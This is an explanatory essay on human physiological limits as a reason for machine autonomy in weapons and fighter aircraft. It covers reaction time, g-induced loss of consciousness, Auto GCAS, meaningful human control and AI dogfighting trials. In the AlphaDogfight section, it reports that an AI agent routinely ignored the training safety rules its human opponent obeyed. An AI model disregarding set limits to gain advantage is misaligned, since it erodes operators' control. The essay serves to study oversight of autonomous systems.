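# Human Physiological Limits as a Reason for Autonomy, and What Becomes of Human Oversight

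## Human limits, degrees of autonomy and the meaning of human control

Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions in a task without a person approving each one. Armed forces and financial firms adopt it for many reasons, including to cut costs and keep people out of danger. In some tasks, however, they adopt it mainly because people cannot physically or mentally do the job. People black out in a tight turn, respond too late, tire on a long watch or fall behind a stream of events. Keeping a person in charge of these tasks is particularly difficult because most of the same limits apply to whoever supervises the machine.

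The guns that warships carry as a last defence against missiles are a clear example. On 30 January 2024, at about 11:30 p.m. local time, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. A senior defence official later confirmed that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, which had used its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). US warships had stopped dozens of earlier attacks with longer-range defences, and the official declined to say why the gun had been necessary this time. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated for CNN that the missile was travelling at about 600 miles per hour, fast enough to cover a mile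 in six seconds, and was about four seconds from impact (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). The gun probably fired for two or three seconds.

No crew could have discussed the matter in that time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as designed to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. Neither Military Times nor CNN reported whether the Gravely's crew had set the gun to fire by itself that night. If the crew had, the human decisions came earlier, when someone switched the weapon on and chose its mode. Do those earlier decisions amount to human control over the shot, or must a person still be able to judge and intervene once the missile is in view?

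### Four limits

The human body can tolerate only limited acceleration, which engineers measure in g, or multiples of normal gravity. At 9 g, a pilot weighs nine times the usual amount. Blood drains from the brain, and the pilot may lose consciousness (G-LOC). An aircraft with nobody aboard can turn as hard as its structure allows. However, the body's limit matters only for people aboard. A pilot at a ground station feels no g and can still make every decision if the communications link is fast and reliable enough.

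Reaction time is the delay between a signal and a person's response to it. It matters when an event lasts seconds or less, as with a missile close to a ship or an order on an electronic exchange.

Endurance is the ability to keep performing over hours or days. A machine can watch an empty sea all night, while a person's attention fades. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that supervisors of autonomous weapons may face both long periods in which too little happens to hold their attention and bursts of activity too fast to follow.

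Tempo is the pace at which decisions must be made. Someone who is quick enough for any one decision can still fall behind when there are many decisions to make, or when an opponent's machines act sooner. Unlike a person's reflexes, tempo therefore depends partly on what other people choose to build.

### From reacting to understanding

Simple reaction time is the shortest time a person needs to respond to a signal, for example by pressing a button when a light comes on. Francis Galton first measured it in the nineteenth century and reported times below 190 milliseconds in young subjects (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). Galton appears to have kept the fastest of three trials, and Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) use a corrected figure of about 208 milliseconds in *The Victorians were still faster than us*. Modern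 laboratories often report slower times, and Woods and colleagues found that this is partly because the computers that run the tests add delays. A reasonable figure for an alert young adult who expects the signal and has only one thing to do is 200 to 250 milliseconds.

Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick showed that the time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a relationship now known as Hick's law. A common form of it is:

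T = a + b log₂ n

T is the average response time, n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for a simple reaction and b is the time added by each doubling of the options. Hick's version used n + 1 because there might be no signal. With illustrative values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b, choosing between two options takes 0.35 seconds, four takes 0.5 and eight takes 0.65. Practice and a natural match between signal and response, such as pressing the left button for the left light, both reduce b.

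These numbers are small: with the same values, an officer choosing between "fire" and "hold" would need about a third of a second, and even the Gravely's crew had that much time. But Hick's law describes people who already know which response goes with which signal. An officer looking at an unidentified radar contact does not know that yet, and finding out takes up most of the decision time.

Researchers describe this part of the task in terms of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Perception means noticing a contact and its speed, height and heading. Comprehension means working out what those facts mean together, for instance that something small, fast and low is more likely to be a missile than an airliner. Projection means anticipating what will happen next, such as whether the object will hit the ship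 or pass behind it. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who misreads a contact's height may misjudge what it is and where it is going.

How long this takes varies widely with the task. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik reviews some of the evidence. The closest civilian comparison she found is with drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they cannot build even minimal awareness of the road. Their understanding improves noticeably up to about seven seconds and more slowly after that. Viteznik proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Drivers are an imperfect guide, because roads are familiar and braking is often safe. An operator with an ambiguous radar track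 has neither advantage, and a commander who must find out whether civilians are near a target may need minutes or much longer. The proposal also exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions, on the grounds that physics sets their timing, so it would have made no difference aboard the Gravely.

Haste also changes how people reason. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, draws on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. People then rely on automatic reasoning, which leads them to settle on one interpretation, suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. An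 operator with two seconds to decide may well feel certain, but that certainty is little evidence that the target is legitimate.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much judgment a task demands of a person also depends on what the machine may do without permission. The usual vocabulary has three terms, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied to robotic weapons and which fit other automated systems equally well:

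- Human in the loop: the machine cannot take the action in question until a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the machine acts by itself and no person can intervene before the action takes effect.

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains. The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with and without such supervision.

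The same weapon can fit different terms depending on how it is operated. The Phalanx has a manual and an automatic mode. In manual mode, it searches, tracks, identifies a threat and recommends firing, but an operator fires, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the gun also opens fire by itself. It then assesses the kill and ceases fire, functions listed in FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. A sailor who watches the display and can stop the gun is on the loop. Because the hardware is the same in both modes, a reviewer could not tell which term applied by inspecting only the gun.

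Nor does the mode settle the matter, because a power to stop the gun is worth little if the engagement ends before anyone can use it. Human Rights Watch recognised this problem and classed weapons with very limited supervision as "fully autonomous", even where a human was formally on the loop. Sharkey uses a finer scale of five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
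2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects one target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks without human involvement.

The first three levels put a human in the loop, but Sharkey accepts the second only if the person has time to deliberate. He rejects the third because operators tend to accept what a computer proposes (automation bias), and considers the fourth worse because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing.

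### The decision window

Whether a person can make real use of a power to approve or stop an action depends on a simple calculation:

decision window = time until the outcome is fixed − sensing time − time the action needs to take effect

The time available to respond begins when the event first becomes detectable. Some of it is spent on sensing, until a person has enough information to decide. Some must be left for what happens after the decision, such as the flight of an interceptor or the delay before a stop command reaches the weapon. A human makes the decision only if the remaining time is longer than a sound judgment takes. If it is shorter, the operator can still press a button but is mostly passing on the machine's recommendation.

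Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears 12 kilometres from a ship. It will arrive in 40 seconds. The ship's sensors need 10 seconds to confirm the track, and its defences need another 10 to destroy the missile once someone gives the order. That leaves 20 seconds for the decision. If the duty officer needs 15 seconds to judge what the object is and whether to fire, the officer has five seconds to spare.

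At twice the speed, the missile arrives in 20 seconds, and if sensing and interception still take 10 seconds each, no time is left for a decision. Because those delays do not shrink with the flight time, a moderate gain in an attacker's speed can push a defender from a human decision to an automatic one.

Machines can also give people more time to decide. If better software cut the sensing time from 10 seconds to four, the officer facing the faster missile would have six seconds. That is still too few for this officer, but a radar picket or an aircraft that spotted the missile at 24 kilometres would restore the original 20. Autonomy in detection and tracking can thus support a human decision about firing. Simultaneous attacks reduce the time for each decision. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer must judge each in turn, the officer has five seconds for each instead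 of 20.

Slow reactions and fatigue increase the time a person needs to make a sound judgment, while a faster tempo shortens the time available or requires more decisions within it. Acceleration directly affects neither the time needed nor the time available, so even where it requires removing the pilot from the cockpit, it is a weak argument for excluding the pilot from the decision.

At one mile, the missile was six seconds from the Gravely. Subtracting two or three seconds for the burst leaves three or four, before any allowance for sensing. Drivers take about that long to begin to be aware of the road. This is a worst case because it assumes that the crew first learned of the missile at one mile. If they had tracked it for a minute beforehand, they could have already identified it and had only to give the order. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that a missile flying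 low over the water may stay out of sight until it is well inside the maximum range of a ship's larger interceptors, so a crew cannot count on having that minute.

### Meaningful human control

The calculation shows whether a person has time to decide, but not what else the person needs. The best-known answer, "meaningful human control", came out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a UK defence minister, Lord Astor, assured Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had taken a looser view, describing an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" away, and as lawful if the system could properly assess the legal principles. In April 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons regulation, pointed out the gap between these statements in *Killer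 Robots* and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The word "meaningful" addressed the worry that merely setting a weapon's parameters could count as human control. Someone always sets some parameters before a weapon operates, and the government relied on this fact. In a June debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of the few defensive systems with an automatic mode. Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters was not enough by itself, a point that remains in dispute. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. When governments held their first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, human control over targeting and attack decisions was the main common ground, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous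 weapons firmly on international agenda*.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, trace the standard to two premises. The first is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. The second premise matters more for fast systems, because a designer can always add a button and a person can press it in a quarter of a second, so having a human in the loop is very little evidence of substantive control.

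Lists of the conditions for substantive control differ. Article 36 originally listed three: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. It did not list time separately, but warned that control would cease to be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed timely consideration. Article 36 (2016) did include time, asking for timely human judgment and a potential for timely intervention, as well as predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Sharkey sets a stricter standard, requiring enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target and the likely harm, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Information, time, the ability to intervene and accountability therefore recur in one form or another.

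The elements of human control depend on one another. Information is of little use to someone without time to absorb it, and it goes out of date, so a judgment made an hour before an attack may rest on a scene that has since changed. Accountability is hard to defend if the person who answers for an attack could not have prevented it.

The word "individual" in Article 36's formula creates a further difficulty for automatic defences. In the law of war, one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has fixed how long an attack may last or how far it may spread. They still hold that a machine must not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. A ship's gun left in automatic mode for an hour might destroy four missiles. If this counts as one attack, the decision to switch the gun on might cover everything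 that followed, but if it counts as four, the crew had to make a judgment about each missile and may not have had time.

Writers also disagree about who, or what, must be able to intervene. Sharkey assigns that role to a commander or operator, which rules out any weapon that completes an engagement before a person can respond. Roff and Moyes accept systems that operate faster than people can, and say these should permit timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human", where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could meet that condition. Roff and Moyes still require a person to activate the system while the information behind that decision is relevant, and for a gun on a warship, activation may be the last point at which anyone aboard has time to think.

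## Acceleration: what high g does to pilots and what removing them gains

Unlike a warship's crew, which stays conscious during an attack however little time it has to decide, a fighter pilot may pass out in a hard turn. Because of this risk, a popular argument for pilotless fighters is that they can out-turn those with a pilot aboard. The physiology behind the argument is solid, but it is much less clear whether it explains why air forces want uncrewed jets.

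### How acceleration cuts off the brain's blood supply

When an aircraft turns hard, the seat pushes the pilot toward the centre of the turn, and everything in the pilot's body becomes heavier in the direction of the feet. Physiologists call this head-to-foot load +Gz. It makes blood harder to lift. In a seated adult the brain is roughly 30 centimetres above the heart, and in normal gravity a column of blood that high lowers the pressure by about 23 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), the usual unit for blood pressure. The loss grows in proportion to the load:

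pressure at the brain ≈ pressure at the heart − 23n

Here n is the load in g. If the average pressure at the heart is 95 mmHg, the brain receives blood at about 72 mmHg in normal gravity, 26 at 3 g and almost nothing at 4 g. This estimate ignores the body's attempts to compensate, but it is close to the observed limit, which *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 4 to 5 g for many people without protection.

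The heart also pumps less blood, because blood collects in the legs and abdomen and less of it returns to the heart. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reflexes that resist this. The heart beats faster and blood vessels tighten, which can maintain blood pressure for a while if the load is moderate or builds slowly. In a sudden turn, blood pressure in the brain may fall before these reflexes take effect.

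Vision usually fails first, because blood must overcome the pressure of the fluid inside the eyeball to enter it. Colours fade and the visual field dims (greyout), then the pilot sees nothing but is still conscious (blackout). If the load continues, the pilot loses consciousness (G-LOC), the muscles go slack and the aircraft is no longer under the pilot's control. Attention, judgment and reactions can deteriorate before that point, and when the load comes on quickly, the visual warnings may be brief or absent.

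Pilots have three main defences against high g. An anti-g suit squeezes the legs and abdomen so less blood collects there. In the anti-g straining manoeuvre, the pilot tenses the lower-body muscles and takes short, forced breaths to raise blood pressure. Pressure breathing supplies air to the mask at above-normal pressure, which raises pressure in the chest and helps maintain the brain's blood supply. As a rule of thumb, a standard suit adds 1 to 1.5 g to a pilot's tolerance and good straining adds about 3 g, while pressure breathing mainly makes straining less tiring. Together they allow trained pilots to fly at up to 9 g, about double the unprotected limit. However, straining takes skill and effort just when the pilot is busiest, and Wang and colleagues warn that pilots may do it less well under a heavy workload.

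### How long pilots are unconscious

The best evidence on timing comes from centrifuges, which spin a person at the end of a long arm. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* (Whinnery and Forster, 2013) analysed 888 losses of consciousness among about 723 healthy people at two US military centrifuges between 1978 and 1992. They included research volunteers, students of aerospace medicine and aircrew in training. At least two investigators timed each episode from videotape, and their timings agreed to within a second.

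When the load rose rapidly to more than 5 g, subjects lost consciousness after an average of 9.7 seconds, and never in less than five. Above 7 g, heavier loads did not shorten the time further. Whinnery and Forster attribute this to the brain's ability to keep working for a few seconds after its blood supply fails, a period whose length does not depend on how far the load exceeds the person's tolerance. An influential curve from 1956 had implied that people would pass out within two to five seconds at such loads, but it was based on only 14 losses of consciousness.

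A pilot can therefore exceed the limit for a second or two and stay awake, so G-LOC mainly restricts sustained turns. The data include only runs in which someone passed out, so they do not show how often that happens at a given load. They also mix subjects who wore anti-g suits and strained with others who did neither, so 9.7 seconds is not a prediction for a fully protected pilot.

*The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) reports the timing of 760 recoveries from the same collection. Subjects were unconscious for 10.4 seconds on average, with a range of 1 to 38 seconds. The average was 8.3 seconds when the centrifuge slowed by at least 1 g per second, and 13.6 seconds when it slowed by less than 0.5 g per second. Operators ended every run as soon as they saw that the subject had passed out, but a single-seat fighter has nobody else aboard to reduce the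 g. An unconscious pilot also stops straining, and so loses much of the protection against high g.

These times exclude the confusion that follows waking. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that performance begins to suffer about 7.4 seconds before the loss of consciousness and stays impaired for an average of 55.6 seconds afterwards. At 250 metres per second, or 900 kilometres per hour, a fighter travels a long way in that time:

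| Interval | Time | Distance at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Start of load to loss of consciousness, shortest | 5 s | 1.25 km |
| Start of load to loss of consciousness, average above 5 g | 9.7 s | 2.4 km |
| Unconscious, average | 10.4 s | 2.6 km |
| Unconscious, longest | 38 s | 9.5 km |
| Impaired after losing consciousness, average | 55.6 s | 13.9 km |

The distance matters most in a dive. At 45 degrees, an aircraft that flies 2.6 kilometres loses more than 1,800 metres of height.

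Surveys show that G-LOC is a regular hazard of the job. Wang and colleagues compiled surveys in which 8.2% of 594 Chinese aircrew, 9% of 65 Australian pilots and 14.8% of 809 Royal Air Force aircrew reported having lost consciousness under g. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 403 UK military pilots in which 21.6% reported at least one episode of altered consciousness, a broader category. These figures cover pilots' histories, not the risk per flight. They may also be too low, since high g interferes with forming new memories, so some pilots may not recall an episode, and the surveys leave out pilots who died in one.

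### What a harder turn gains

Removing the pilot would allow an aircraft to turn at more than 9 g. The benefit is easy to calculate. In a level turn at n g, the wings produce lift equal to n times the aircraft's weight. Part of that lift holds the aircraft up. The rest, which by Pythagoras's theorem is √(n² − 1) times the weight, pulls it sideways around the turn. Dividing the sideways acceleration by the speed v gives the rate at which the aircraft changes direction:

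turn rate = g√(n² − 1) / v

In this formula, g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and the result is in radians per second. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft in a 9 g turn rotates 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees, per second. In a 12 g turn it rotates about 27 degrees per second. The 12 g aircraft would reverse direction in 6.7 seconds, against 9 seconds for the 9 g aircraft, with a turn radius of about 530 metres instead of 710. Two seconds is a large advantage in a close dogfight, where each side is trying to point its weapons at the other.

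But turn rate depends on speed as much as on g. The 9 g aircraft could also turn at 27 degrees per second by slowing to about 187 metres per second, if its wings could still lift nine times its weight at that speed. Skilled pilots already manage their speed with this trade-off in mind.

Turning at higher g also requires a stronger, and therefore heavier, aircraft. The wings of a 5,000-pound aircraft must carry 45,000 pounds in a 9 g turn and 60,000 pounds in a 12 g turn, and the mountings for the engine, fuel and weapons need strengthening too. The added weight leaves less capacity for fuel and payload on every flight, including the many on which the aircraft never turns that hard.

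Hard turns also use up speed. The drag that comes from producing lift grows with the square of the lift, so going from 9 g to 12 g at the same speed and height increases it by 78%. Unless the engine can overcome that drag, the aircraft must slow down or descend. As it slows, its wings can no longer produce enough lift for 12 g, so it may hold the higher turn rate only briefly.

Missiles further reduce the value of agility. With no pilot and a small, stiff body, an air-to-air missile can pull several tens of g. It steers toward the point where its path will meet the target's, so it does not have to follow the target around the turn. In a standard textbook model of missile guidance, the missile may need about three times the target's sideways acceleration. That is 27 g against an aircraft turning at 9 g and 36 g against one turning at 12 g, so a missile capable of 40 g could hit either. A missile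 limited to 30 g, or one that has lost speed near the end of its range, might miss the more agile aircraft. The extra 3 g would help in some encounters but would not make an aircraft safe from modern missiles.

### Does g explain pilotless fighters?

The Fury, an uncrewed jet now owned by the US defence company Anduril, was designed to withstand no more g than crewed fighters, which suggests that the body's limit is not the main reason for removing pilots. If it were, designers should be building aircraft that turn harder than crewed ones. The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury* reports that the jet's original designer, Blue Force Technologies, wanted it to withstand up to 9 g for short periods and 4.5 g for longer ones, at around 20,000 feet. Rosenberg's *Anduril acquires Blue Force Technologies, entering large UAV market* also gives 9 g as the intended maximum, which crewed fighters already reach.

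The figure for longer turns, about 4.5 g, is even further below what a pilot could bear. Many people can tolerate it without a suit or straining, and a trained pilot using both could do so comfortably. At 250 metres per second, 4.5 g gives a turn rate of only about 10 degrees per second. The constraint is probably engine thrust, which a designer cannot increase by leaving out the cockpit.

The g argument is stronger when it concerns turns below 9 g. A pilot in a hard turn has to strain, and may see poorly and think more slowly. A computer can repeat the same turn without these effects, which is an advantage even if the two aircraft have identical limits. But this advantage was not prominent in the early case for the Fury, which began as a concept for a low-flying reconnaissance drone. The Air Force had no requirement for one, and someone at the briefing suggested that the company consider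 playing the enemy in training exercises instead.

The reasons given for that role mostly concerned cost and the number of opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which funded work on the Fury through a programme called Bandit, promised training "at greatly reduced costs compared to current manned capabilities" in an announcement quoted by The War Zone. The programme's manager added that fighter pilots could train against realistic numbers of opponents. Neither statement mentioned g. Scott Bledsoe, then the company's president, said that electronic capabilities mattered more than top speed for this work. According to company data, the vast majority of the Air Force's training demand involved combat beyond visual range, where tight turns matter less.

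Blue Force Technologies aimed for the Fury to cost less than $5,000 per flying hour, when an F-35A fighter cost about $36,000, and for a purchase price toward the lower end of a range from $2 million to $20 million. Removing the pilot accounts for only part of such savings. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or oxygen system and can be smaller, but the Fury was also meant to be about half the size of an F-16 and to use an engine from a family common in business jets.

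Cost was also central to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force's plan for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. The Fury later became a prototype for it. *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the programme as a response to the unsustainable price of fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that each CCA would cost $25 million to $30 million, about a tenth of the $300 million expected for a new crewed fighter. There is reason to be cautious about these forecasts, because an earlier programme from which the CCA descends had aimed for $3 million per aircraft. Even so, the price difference is large enough to explain much of the interest. The Air Force initially planned for at least 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 500 crewed fighters.

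Low cost also makes an aircraft easier to risk. The Air Force has used the word "attritable" for aircraft that are cheap enough to lose on dangerous missions but still capable enough to be useful. Only an uncrewed aircraft can be expendable in this way, because a low price doesn't make a pilot's life less valuable. Being able to risk an aircraft without risking a pilot is a stronger reason for removing the pilot than gaining a few extra g.

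The evidence that removing the pilot increases range is weaker. The War Zone reports that the Fury was designed to fly for just over four hours and to provide two 40-minute training sessions 150 nautical miles from base. A typical contractor's jet provided 20 minutes at 100 nautical miles. But much of that improvement could come from an efficient engine and a new design, and crewed aircraft can also fly for four hours.

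None of these motives by itself requires the aircraft to make its own decisions, because a pilot could fly it from the ground. Autonomy is needed partly because of the number of aircraft. Bledsoe wanted one operator to supervise four to eight Furies, loading planned manoeuvres before the fight and intervening with a set of predefined actions. One person cannot pay enough attention to eight jets to fly them all by hand, and employing more people would cost more, so the aircraft must do most of the flying.

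### Taking control from an unconscious pilot

Acceleration is a much stronger reason for machine control when a pilot is still aboard. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It helps pilots who are distracted or disoriented as well as those who have passed out.

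According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain ahead. Air Force Reserve Command says that when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 g. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the manoeuvre, as Defence Blog notes. In the terms used for weapons, the pilot is on the loop while conscious and out of the loop when unconscious.

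The system cannot wait for the pilot's permission to act. Suppose a pilot passes out 1,000 metres above flat ground in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second. The aircraft is losing about 177 metres of height every second and will hit the ground in 5.7 seconds. A 5 g pull-up uses about 450 metres of height, so it must begin within about three seconds, even if the wings are already level. The average subject in the centrifuge data was unconscious for more than ten seconds, which is too long to approve the pull-up in time.

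Real cases have followed this pattern. In 2016 a student pilot from an international training squadron in Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the incident as the system's fourth confirmed save. According to Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, the aircraft was at 8,760 feet and travelling at 652 knots when the recovery began. The instructor was conscious, understood the danger and was calling on the student to pull up, but could do nothing if the student did not respond. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery.

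Two other pilots lost consciousness near a training range in Nevada, one at 2,600 feet above the ground and the other at 4,000. Both woke during the automatic pull-up and helped complete it. The Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Futurism, concluded that the pilots' own actions would have come too late to prevent a crash.

The designers also had to keep the system from activating unnecessarily. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unnecessary intervention could spoil an attack or create a new danger, which would give pilots good reason to switch the system off. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists activating only when needed as the first requirement and preventing collisions as the second. The system therefore leaves the pilot in charge until very little time remains to avoid a crash. AFRL's tests, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic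 pull-ups without a failure.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated company page, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system entered service, a forecast reported by Edwards Air Force Base predicted it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the Air Force's F-16s. It has already saved more people than forecast. Not all of those saved were unconscious. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

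The system also reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, specifically to protect pilots who lose consciousness.

Few people object to this loss of human control, since Auto GCAS has one narrow job, almost any pilot would want it done, and a conscious pilot can overrule the system. An unnecessary activation usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing. A weapon that fires at the wrong aircraft causes harm that no override can undo, so the success of Auto GCAS is weak evidence for letting a machine choose targets without human approval.

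## Air combat trials: how AI agents fly fighters and who can overrule them

Auto GCAS uses fixed rules to control an F-16 for a few seconds, then returns the aircraft to the pilot. Since 2019, US military researchers have also tested AI agents, which are programs that fly a fighter through an entire fight. Many times a second, an agent takes in data about its own aircraft and its opponent and decides how to move the controls. It learns through practice, so engineers do not have to write a rule for every situation. An agent can fly well without also deciding whom to shoot, and the US Air Force has so far kept those two jobs separate.

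### The AlphaDogfight Trials

On 20 August 2020, an AI agent called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (close-range air combat). This was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held to build trust in autonomous air combat. Eight teams competed over three days to face the pilot, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, developed Falco and competed against teams including Lockheed Martin's.

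The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force Weapons School's instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. The contest took only ten minutes, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. Nine months earlier, at the first trial, the agents had struggled just to fly the aircraft.

Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well and gradually adjusts to earn more. A designer might, for example, reward it for pointing its nose at the opponent and penalise it for hitting the ground. Heron chose a model-free method, so Falco learned directly which control movements tended to earn reward in each situation, without a separate component for predicting where either aircraft would go. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said this allowed training to start on the first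 day. A predictive model would have been hard to build, and a bad one would have made the agent worse.

An agent that practises against a single opponent may learn to exploit only that opponent's weaknesses. Heron therefore created a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and neural-network designs. Falco trained against them for about five weeks, in billions of simulated dogfights. Bell believed this variety enabled Falco to beat every opponent it met, including the human.

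Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second (10 Hz), an interval less than half the time an alert person needs to react to a simple signal. But quick updates cannot fully explain its success, because many of the agents it beat seemed to Bell to be updating at about 50 Hz. Heron had focused on smooth control. At 10 Hz, Falco had to predict its own path about three seconds ahead to keep an opponent in its sights.

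Smoothness helped because of how the simulation handled gunfire. Instead of a gun, each aircraft had an invisible one-degree cone extending 3,000 feet from its nose, and an opponent inside the cone took damage. If one degree is the cone's full angle, it was about 17 feet across at 1,000 feet and 52 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew straight at each other, both did damage, but Lockheed's agent kept drifting off target for fractions of a second. Bell said Heron won many of its fights in those moments.

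### What the win depended on

The simulation gave Falco the exact state of both aircraft at all times. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and had to work out from the view what the opponent was doing. Falco was therefore spared the task of keeping track of the other aircraft, which accounts for much of a pilot's skill in a real dogfight.

The agent also ignored the safety rules that pilots follow in training, which keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun attacks from nearly head-on. Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed the programme, said both sides routinely broke these limits. But Banger had spent years obeying them, and felt that the agent exploited his reluctance to risk a collision or take a head-on shot. The rules would not apply in a war, so the agent's advantage was partly real. An air force could also accept the risk of collision more readily with nobody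 aboard, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take head-on shots for him.

The conditions favoured the human in one respect, because Banger could change tactics between fights while Falco could not learn during the event. In the last fight, Banger descended to the minimum permitted altitude. This was sensible because Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half the situations where they were defending. Heron had concentrated on the problem before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit.

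Banger sat in an ordinary chair and felt no g-forces, so the result is not evidence about g tolerance. The fight would probably have been harder for him in a real aircraft.

The trial also did not test a decision to fire. Bell said that because of the cone, Heron did not have to teach the agent when to pull the trigger, a skill for which there was very little data. Falco only had to point its nose at an opponent that was always an enemy under the rules of the game. Banger had no authority over Falco, since his only role was to fight it.

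### From simulation to a real F-16

DARPA's wider programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), next put agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each flew their own agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from simulation.

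Until then, the Air Force had kept machine learning out of systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely, because the risk was high and independent control was lacking, as Kohler (2024) explains in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the agent by a separate means, so they were "on the loop" in the terms used for weapons.

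In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock battles against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. It flew defensively at first, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Across 21 test flights since December 2022, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes loading new software while the jet was in the air. The safety pilots never had to disengage an AI agent during the dogfights.

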